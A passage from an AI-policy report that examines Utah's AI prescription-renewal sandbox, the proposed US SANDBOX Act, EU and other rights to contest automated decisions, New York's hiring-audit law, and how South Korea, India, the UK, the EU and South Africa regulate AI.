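About three months after the service began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had told the office of a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of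 them for later phases.

More detailed figures came after five months, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. One or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals. In a typical 100 requests, the results would look like this:

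| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Do not renew automatically | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Do not renew automatically | Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 9 |

The 97% approval rate is biased upward. A second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first doctor questioned, not the 66 that the first doctor approved, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the Airlock's findings suggest that doctors may become less critical as they get used to a reliable system. The state has started an independent review, which should help with some of these problems.

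The AI's caution is reassuring, but it may not last. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would change the product partway through the test, and the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply to it.

#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, since someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without reassessment, a patient could stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians later objected to any plan to let AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

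The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials answered that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the AI had to ask about side effects, allergies and interactions. They also noted that the board is advisory, and suggested that its members, 11 of whom had signed the letter, should have agreed on it in a public meeting.

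The state had a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because while a doctor approves each renewal, a patient is probably no worse off than with an ordinary telehealth service. But this doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, when a patient could take the medicine before any doctor reviews the decision. In its reply, the state also didn't claim that officials had consulted the board before the launch. It invited the board to review data and future proposals, and the two sides have since formed a joint working group.

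The dispute improved the process. New proposals now go to the working group, and the office says approved outside evaluators will also examine them. It would have been wiser to involve the board from the start, because its members could have raised the same concerns before any patient used the system.

#### The October 2026 expansion

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the programme. Its original term ended in October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision by the office. By then the state had also authorised Legion Health to renew psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, and in October it announced three more health pilots. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that these pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

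August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes for women. Nolla Health's system goes further by diagnosing acne and issuing a patient's first prescription. It is limited to adults whose acne is not severe and to treatments applied to the skin. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The next 500 get their prescriptions directly from the AI, and a doctor reviews them afterwards.

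Published accounts of Nolla's supervision differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor approving each prescription in the first stage and daily checks in the second. The state instead describes two independent doctors and weekly checks, and says the system must reach at least 95% agreement with no missed hard stops before it can advance. With 100 patients, an observed agreement rate of 95% would be compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. That uncertainty is reasonable to accept for acne cream, since a mistake is usually mild and reversible.

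The state can learn little about Nolla from Doctronic's early results, because they concern patients whom a human doctor had already diagnosed and treated, and all of them come from a period when doctors still approved every decision. The state has reduced the risk of the new pilot mainly by choosing a mild condition.

Utah's agreements also cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. A company that relies on an agency's informal restraint could face enforcement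 if the agency changes its mind.

### Selection, capture and risk to the public

Firms in sandboxes are not representative of the AI industry. Regulators choose firms that are cooperative, organised and ready to test, and the most careless firms have little reason to apply. Sandboxes can also leave out the questions that firms most want answered. Applicants to the Airlock's pilot most often asked whether their product counted as a medical device, and three of the four firms that finished had wanted to explore this. The agency left the question out because time was short and other regulatory partners were working on it, so the pilot's results offered little help with it. The second phase did take it up.

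Small cohorts make this worse. Four or seven products can reveal that a rule is unclear, since one good example is enough, but they can't show how often a type of product fails. Utah could learn more from its larger numbers by randomly assigning eligible patients to AI renewal or ordinary renewal and comparing their health. Agreement with a doctor is only a substitute for measuring health, and a weak one when doctors often disagree with each other.

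Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, is harder to detect. Staff who work closely with a company for a year may start to see its success as their own. Utah's office must both foster innovation and protect the public, and Doctronic's founders say they chose the state partly because it was friendly to technology. The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona. If states compete for such firms, each will be tempted to offer easier terms.

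The evidence does not show that companies have captured Utah's office. The office published the medical board's criticism along with its own reply, and it made the test for phase two stricter. Still, much of what it knows about Doctronic comes from the company itself. Independent audits would be the best protection, especially if the company doesn't choose the auditors and the auditors publish their results.

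The amount a regulator learns also depends on how much risk it lets the public bear. Nobody acted on the outputs of Airlock products, so they could not harm patients through treatment decisions, but the tests also could not show what happens to patients who rely on them. Utah can find that out only by letting patients rely on the AI. This is defensible if patients know about it and can easily reach a doctor, and if the likely mistakes are reversible. But most patients who want a quick refill probably don't think of themselves as taking part in an experiment, even if they have clicked to accept a disclosure.

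### The proposed SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, a US bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would apply the waiver model to federal rules. AI companies could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations for two years, renewable for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe their product's risks and how they would reduce them. The office would also report to Congress on rules that it might change permanently.

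The bill's supporters argue that agencies wrote many rules without foreseeing the products those rules now block, and that changing a federal rule takes years. Cruz presents the bill as a way to keep the United States ahead of China. Utah offers a better argument, because the state cannot settle the federal questions about its pilots, which leaves companies and patients dependent on signals from the FDA. A formal waiver with written conditions would be clearer than those signals, and more open than the unpublished American arrangements for testing frontier models.

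Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, say the bill would let companies experiment on the public while avoiding rules that protect health and safety. They also object that the White House office could overrule an expert agency that had refused a waiver. This is a serious weakness, because a company that failed to persuade the experts could appeal to an office much closer to the president, which would also create opportunities for political favours. In Utah, by contrast, the licensing regulator must sign every agreement, so it can block a trial it considers unsafe.

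Ten years is also very long for an experiment. Utah limits the first term to 12 months and allows at most two one-year extensions. After a decade, a company would have built a business around its exemption, and its employees, customers and investors would resist ending it. Reversing the waiver would then be "costly and slow", as Collingridge warned. Congress could keep most of the bill's benefits while giving the responsible agency a veto, limiting waivers to two or three years, and requiring publication of the results even when a trial fails.

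## What do rights-based rules add?

Institutes, policy directions and sandboxes all rely on officials to notice a problem and act on it. A rights-based rule lets the affected person start the process, and sometimes finish it in court against the government's wishes. The EU has an elaborate set of such rules for AI, but legislators have postponed much of the AI Act. As of December 2026, most of the protection people can use therefore comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

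### One refusal, from notice to remedy

Suppose a welfare office in an EU country refuses Elena housing benefit in December 2026. The office's software compared her application with past fraud cases and gave it a high risk score, and the office rejects nearly every application that scores that high.

| Step | Law Elena can use now | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | GDPR Articles 13 to 15, for solely automated decisions | Article 26(11), also for decisions in which AI only assists |
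| Explanation | GDPR Article 15 | Article 86 |
| Human review | GDPR Article 22, and the national law that authorises the system | A duty on the office to assign competent human overseers, but no personal right to review |
| Complaint | GDPR Article 77, to the data-protection authority | Article 85, to the authority that enforces the Act |
| Remedy | National appeal, and GDPR Articles 79 and 82 | Fines, where national law allows them against public bodies |

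The gap at the notice step matters because an office can put an official between the score and the refusal letter and then argue that the decision was not solely automated, so Elena may never learn that software was involved.

If Elena does find out, she can ask for an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that explanation must contain in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which procedure and principles had actually been applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Elena might learn, for example, that her score would have been acceptable if she had not moved house twice in a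 year. A firm that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to the authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part, which the GDPR often does not. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

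Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can insist on human intervention and contest the decision. A welfare office usually relies on an authorising law instead, and that law must supply the safeguards, so the quality of Elena's review depends on how carefully her parliament wrote it. Kenya's 2019 data law is more direct. According to Gutiérrez, an organisation must notify people in writing of a solely automated decision, and they can then ask it to reconsider or make a new decision.

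In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws heavily on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply to Elena's case if the official almost always follows the software.

A complaint to the data-protection authority obliges it to investigate and tell Elena the outcome. A complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act is weaker, since the authority that receives it only has to take it into account in its monitoring. Neither complaint gets her the money, which requires an ordinary appeal against the refusal. That appeal may succeed without any mention of AI if the office got her circumstances wrong. She can also claim compensation under the GDPR for damage caused by a breach. The AI Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches,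 but these go to the state.

### What the 2026 delay changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the technical requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. These now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, including public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed duties include notifying Elena and assessing the system's effect on fundamental rights.

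Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and its start date is still 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. Elena would therefore have trouble relying on it before December 2027.

She may have to wait much longer. The duties generally don't apply to a system already in service when they begin until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the welfare office bought its software in 2025 and doesn't change it, a refusal in early 2030 could still fall outside the Act. An office planning to buy new software also has a reason to install it before December 2027.

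Some of the Act already applies, though the rules described here don't help someone whose benefit application failed. The first bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Bans on systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material started on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date as the deadline for older image, audio, video and text generators to mark their output as artificial.

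Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on national authorities that were not ready. The missing standards are a fair reason to postpone the requirements on accuracy or data quality. They are a poor reason to postpone notice, because an office doesn't need a technical standard to say in its letter that software scored the application.

### Assessing rights before deployment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a deployer first uses certain high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private firms that provide public services, which can include education, healthcare and housing, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that it also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health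 insurance, but that systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to carry out an assessment.

The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and which specific harms they could face. It must also say who will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the authority that enforces the Act. In Elena's case, the office would have had to think about tenants who move often, and to set up a way to complain, before it refused anyone.

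Nobody has much experience with the rights assessment the EU AI Act introduces. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, point out that established methods assess one right or a group of related rights, such as privacy or disability rights. The new assessment may have to consider all fundamental rights at once. The Act's preamble lists 17 rights, which Lewis and colleagues trace to 23 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They warn that the uncertainty could burden public bodies and small firms most. The European Commission's AI Office is supposed to supply a template questionnaire, which will help with the form but probably not with hard judgements, such as how many wrongly refused tenants are too many.

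The assessment also has no minimum standard to meet. The deployer evaluates its own plans, and Article 27 does not require it to wait for the authority's approval. The duty has not yet taken effect, so there is no evidence on whether these assessments change what deployers do.

### Canada, the Council of Europe and Brazil

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system, and to publish the result. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, each covering a quarter of the possible range. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people about the automation, explain decisions to them and tell them how they can challenge those decisions.

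A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its risk score, which encourages departments to adopt safeguards. The deduction would move a system with a score of 55% from the third level to the second, where the software may decide alone. A department can therefore remove the human decision-maker based on its own answers.

The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to make older systems comply. Legally, it is a policy direction that binds departments but not companies. A bill that would have regulated private AI lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Canadians therefore have clearer protection when software refuses them a federal benefit than when a bank's software refuses them a loan.

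The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty's duties bind only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. It requires countries to ensure that people can get enough information to contest an AI-assisted decision and can complain to a competent authority. For private companies that are not acting for the state, each country may either apply the treaty's duties or take other appropriate measures, so the rules for these companies could differ widely between countries that have ratified it.

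The Council's impact-assessment method, HUDERIA, is voluntary. An assessor first analyses the setting in which the system will operate and consults the people it may affect. The assessor then judges each possible harm by its severity, likelihood, reversibility and the number of people exposed, and draws up a plan to reduce it. Considering reversibility would help Elena, because someone who loses even a small monthly payment can lose their home. HUDERIA seems better suited than Canada's questionnaire to the wide range of rights that Article 27 covers. But consultation costs money, and two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same system.

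Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would give people the right to get information about AI systems, receive an understandable explanation of their decisions, challenge those decisions, ask for human intervention, and have discriminatory bias corrected. The Senate passed a revised version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill is not yet law, so nobody can rely on it. Brazil's existing data-protection law lets people request a review of a solely automated decision but does not require a human to carry out the review, a gap the bill would fill.

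### What happened to New York's hiring audits

Much of the best evidence on compliance comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. US agencies use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

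Early compliance looked very low. Consumer Reports' *New Research* summarises a study in which investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. But each employer decides whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted no audit is breaking the law or has no such tool. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this.

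Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for well over a year and found 116 audits, published in 44 reports by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The law does not cover all such software, so the difference overstates non-compliance, but 2% still seems too low.

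The audits were also less informative than they looked. Most reported ratios did not suggest a breach of the 0.8 rule, but many audits lacked data on candidates' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that including the missing candidates could often change the result. Suppose a tool advances 150 of 300 men and 135 of 300 women whose sex is on file, a ratio of 0.9, and another 400 candidates did not state their sex. If half of those 400 were men, of whom 120 advanced, and half were women, of whom 60 advanced, the true ratio would be about 0.72.

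Averages can hide discrimination too. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study which found that tools can pass an audit and still discriminate by race and role. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for analyst jobs. A tool advances 40 white applicants in each group, but 48 Black applicants for warehouse jobs and only 24 for analyst jobs. The ratio of Black to white selection rates looks acceptable at 0.9 for both jobs combined, but it is 0.6 for analyst jobs.

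EU legislators have dealt with part of the data problem. The 2026 amendment allows, but does not require, deployers as well as providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and anonymised or artificial data would not be enough.

#### Enforcement since 2025

A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the city's enforcement was weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department agreed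 to most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better routing of complaints.

The department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities. These changes may well improve compliance, since penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a larger budget is not yet evidence that compliance has improved. The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that the Comptroller had found that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools.

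Even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would not make hiring fair, because the law requires disclosure but sets no minimum ratio. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that, under the city's guidance, an employer does not have to act on a bad audit. The pressure to act comes from anti-discrimination law. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already sets the right test for any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the part of the act covering practices with discriminatory effects.

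The two kinds of law interact badly because a published audit with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, which gives an employer with a biased tool a good reason to decide that the audit law doesn't cover it. The EU's rules partly address this problem. A provider that decides its system falls within a listed high-risk area but poses no significant risk must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show authorities the reasons on request. New York has no equivalent record of employers that exempt themselves.

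### Rights that come too late

Critics object that a right of this kind helps people only after they have been harmed, and leaves enforcement to the person least able to pursue it. The objection is largely correct about individual complaints. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If half of them learn that software was involved, half of those ask for an explanation, half of those complain and half of the complaints succeed, about 62 people get a remedy. Telling everyone that software was involved would raise the number only to 125. An authority that made the office fix the system could help all 1,000 people and everyone who applied later.

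Assessment before deployment answers the objection in principle, but New York's experience suggests that it works only if someone outside the organisation checks who should have done an assessment and whether it is any good. Article 27 provides for a report to an authority, which is better than a web page that may go unread. The authority will still need staff who can recognise a bad assessment. New York's department missed 17 problems, so this can't be taken for granted.

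Collective cases have a better record. In 2020, after civil-society groups sued, a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined official data to flag possible welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind it violated the right to private life, so claimants did not each have to prove that the system had harmed them. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that an age discrimination claim against Workday, which makes hiring software, could proceed on a preliminary basis as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates, but the ruling spared many rejected applicants from starting separate cases.

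The 2026 amendment also linked the AI Act to the EU's directive on collective consumer actions earlier than planned. Since July, consumer groups have been able to use that directive against businesses that break the Act. This probably won't help Elena, because her dispute is with a public authority.

Regulators can also act on their own initiative, at least in law, as when data-protection authorities open investigations. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, equality bodies and other public defenders of fundamental rights can obtain information about a system through the authority that enforces the Act, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The original text let these bodies directly demand documentation kept under the Act. The new route may suit a small equality body that doesn't know whom to ask, but it depends on the enforcing authority acting promptly.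 The amendment also requires the two to cooperate closely.

### Collective and catastrophic risks

Rights-based rules are poorly suited to diffuse harms, which often have no identifiable victim. For example, a person who might die in an AI-assisted pandemic has no decision to contest today.

According to Gutiérrez, some civil-society groups argue that human-rights duties apply whatever risk level an official assigns to a system, whereas the duties in a risk-based law depend on the classification. Elena's case supports them, because she has her GDPR rights now but won't have her AI Act rights until the rules on what counts as high-risk are in place. But this argument is about harms to individuals that a classification misses, and it doesn't show that anyone could use a right to prevent a catastrophe.

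Rights-based rules can address some collective harms. The SyRI judgment protected everyone whose data the government might have combined, including people who never knew about it, and a statistical audit can reveal discrimination that no single applicant could prove. Such judgments and audits work when one system harms many people, but they do little about harm that comes from many systems at once, such as a general fall in demand for junior staff.

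The objection mostly holds for catastrophic risk. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can enforce these duties, but no private person can bring a claim like Elena's to prevent a disaster. The most useful individual right may belong to the developers' own employees, who may know about a danger months before any outside tester gets access to the model. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, so an engineer who sees a company skip a required safety evaluation can report it with legal protection against dismissal.

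## How have governments combined these instruments?

The EU combined duties for AI developers, rules for sandboxes and several individual rights in one act. Most governments have instead added AI to their existing laws and institutions. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026 and found six recurring legal arrangements, which they call architectures.

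### Six legal architectures

| Architecture | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One statute with subordinate rules | Parliament passes a general AI law and the government adds details by decree | South Korea |
| Inherited EU law | The EU supplies the binding rules and the national government adds guidance | Germany |
| Distributed guidance | Many bodies publish guidance, and there is no general AI statute | United Kingdom |
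| Announced strategy | A strategy sets the direction while a general AI bill is pending | Kenya |
| Sector-only binding law | Binding rules cover a few sectors and guidance covers the rest | Taiwan |
| Proposal only | A bill is pending and nothing is in force | Chile |

Several countries fit these categories badly. Like Kenya's, Brazil's general bill is still pending, but Brazil already has three binding instruments, covering crime, the courts and elections. Switzerland has only one relevant instrument. Expert reviewers told Schwab and colleagues that the country relies on the AI Act's reach over companies outside the EU, so its arrangement resembles Germany's even though it is not an EU member. India and South Africa are in none of the six groups.

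The categories also describe only the rules on general-purpose AI. Kenya, categorised as "announced strategy", has no binding law on that subject, but its 2019 data law already lets people ask an organisation to reconsider a solely automated decision.

Governments rarely get as far as writing detailed rules under a general AI law. Of the 101 instruments in the sample, six are regulations or agency rules that implement a statute, and only one of those, South Korea's decree, implements a general AI law.

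### South Korea

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, a month before its parliament passed the AI Framework Act, or AI Basic Act. The act took effect in January 2026 together with an enforcement decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the act, and a national committee chaired by the president coordinates the ministries.

The act requires "AI business operators", which include both developers and deployers, to assess and manage risk. Under the decree, the strictest rules apply only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, are state of the art, and meet a test of how severe their effects could be. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, although its developer can argue otherwise. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's presumption but not Korea's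 strictest rules, regardless of its capabilities. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, more of the most capable models will fall below the Korean threshold.

The decree also determines part of the act's scope. The act exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security, and leaves the details of the exemption to the president's decree. The government can therefore change the exemption without returning to parliament, which allows quick corrections but also lets it widen the exemption with little debate.

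Korean officials have put guidance before punishment in the act's first year. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon Web Services regards this approach as a useful example for other countries. Amazon sells AI services, so its approval is better evidence of the burden on companies than of protection for the public. As passed, the act also set a maximum fine of only 30 million won, about $20,000, which would hardly deter a large developer.

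Since then Korea has mostly added support and guidance. Under amendments that took effect on 21 July, public bodies must give AI products early consideration when they buy, and the state will support people at a disadvantage in using AI. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that businesses were still concerned about how to tell which AI counts as "high-impact". In August the government published national ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) reports that experts thought the principles' effect would depend on what each sector did with them, and that the government promised checklists organisations could use to assess themselves.

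The largest gap is that neither the act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Voluntary guidelines for the financial sector ask firms to report unusually early, telling their supervisor immediately about an incident that could threaten the wider financial system, even if it has not happened yet. In July the government was consulting on a notice for operators of the most powerful models that might close part of the gap.

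It is also unclear how firmly the Korean act requires developers to test their models. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the act as a binding provision that reaches the company that built the model. The act refers to broader concerns, including public health, critical infrastructure and financial stability, but doesn't name any catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

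### India

India's plans are much more extensive than its binding rules. The government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and published its AI Governance Guidelines in November. The guidelines propose a governance group, advised by an expert committee, to coordinate ministries and regulators. They would also assign testing and research to the safety institute and create regulatory sandboxes and a national database of AI incidents.

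The bodies with established powers are older. CERT-In, the national agency for responding to cyberattacks, already requires organisations to report certain incidents within six hours, and its guidance now includes attacks that use AI to exploit weaknesses. The Reserve Bank of India supervises banks, but it has not instructed them to follow its advisory committee's AI recommendations, which include independent audits and test attacks to find flaws in systems.

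The new bodies are harder to assess. Schwab and colleagues list the safety institute as having no enforcement powers. They recorded what each body is formally allowed to do but did not check its staff or budget, so the listing doesn't show how much testing the institute does. The incident database was not operating at the end of July 2026. The guidelines recommend the governance group, the expert committee and the sandboxes, but a recommendation does not by itself give a body members, money or authority over a regulator.

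Only one of India's nine instruments on general-purpose AI is binding, a February 2026 amendment to the rules for online platforms. Under it, a platform that fails to report certain offences can lose "safe harbour", its legal protection from liability for what users post. The amendment places no duty on the company that built the model. India's data-protection statute gives people rights such as access and correction, but no specific right to contest an automated decision.

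India has separated incident reporting from punishment. Under the guidelines, a report to the database should carry no threat of a penalty, and the Reserve Bank's committee recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach". This could make companies more candid. American aviation has long had a similar confidential reporting scheme, but airlines must also report serious accidents. India's plan has no equivalent duty for AI developers, so the database could fill with minor problems from conscientious firms and miss the worst failures.

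### The United Kingdom

Britain started with advice and technical capacity. Ministers published their AI principles in March 2023, and the AI safety institute opened that November. Britain now has sixteen instruments on general-purpose AI. Twelve are guidance or otherwise non-binding, two are strategies, and two are statutes on online safety and crime.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs the institute and leads on AI policy. Four of the main regulators, those for communications, competition, data protection and finance, work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum helps them agree on advice, but none can give orders to the others. Existing data-protection and equality law covers much of the harm to individuals.

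The institute still relies on developers' cooperation, and British law does not require them to report serious AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues found only one operative provision on reporting, and it comes from the institute itself. In it, the institute asks only that firms have a procedure, so a developer could comply with a well-written one that it never uses.

In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. His office set out the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester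 Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The Cabinet committee could improve coordination within months. The compact might eventually fill the gaps in reporting and independent testing. There is a fair case for starting abroad, because a developer that dislikes a purely British law can release its models late in Britain or stop cooperating with the institute. But an agreement that both the United States and China would sign may be vague and could take years. In the meantime, Parliament could pass a short bill that requires developers to report serious incidents and gives the institute a right to test models, then amend it to match whatever the G20 agrees.

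### The European Union

The EU began with binding law and is still building much of the technical capacity to enforce it. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that the EU gained powers to enforce those duties and impose sanctions in August 2026, when the first transparency duties also took effect.

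The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. No other evaluation body in the sample can act on its findings in this way. METR, an American evaluation organisation, has a contract to help the AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. The Commission has promised to fund further evaluation capacity, including for cybersecurity, by 2027.

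The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems and run the sandboxes. Prabhakar and colleagues note that this arrangement depends on coordination and on enough capacity at both levels. The July 2026 amendment simplified incident reporting by letting some providers report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities.

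Apart from the postponed high-risk rules and the missing technical standards, the EU has a gap in its incident handling. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the act sets no deadline in days, so a late report is hard to prove. Each developer reports only on its own models, and no body is specifically responsible for combining the reports if the same failure appears in several companies' models. The AI Office may also have too few staff. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that developers could end up leading the implementation of the code of practice meant to guide them.

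Schwab and colleagues found that the EU was the only jurisdiction with general binding law in all four areas they studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act, so its close fit is unsurprising.

The four portfolios cover the main types of risk with different instruments:

| Type of risk | South Korea | India | United Kingdom | European Union |
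|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model capabilities | Statutory duties, strictest above a computing threshold | Voluntary guidelines | Tests by agreement with developers | Binding duties on developers |
| Harm to individuals' rights | Data-protection law | Data-protection law, with no specific right to contest automated decisions | Data-protection and equality law | GDPR now, more of the AI Act later |
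| Product failure in a regulated sector | Duties for high-impact AI, and sector regulators | Sector regulators | Sector regulators and their sandboxes | Product-safety law now, AI Act duties from August 2028 |
| Diffuse social or economic effects | Ethics principles and support for disadvantaged users | Rules for online platforms | Monitoring of AI markets by the competition authority | Labels on AI-generated content |

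Each measure in the last row deals with a small part of the problem. For example, labelling AI-generated pictures may help preserve trust in photographs, but it doesn't help junior employees whose jobs disappear.

### South Africa

South Africa tried to design a whole portfolio at once, and as of early December 2026 it has no national AI policy. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), published for comment on 10 April, proposed seven new bodies:

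- a national AI commission to coordinate policy
- an ethics board
- a regulatory authority to audit and certify systems
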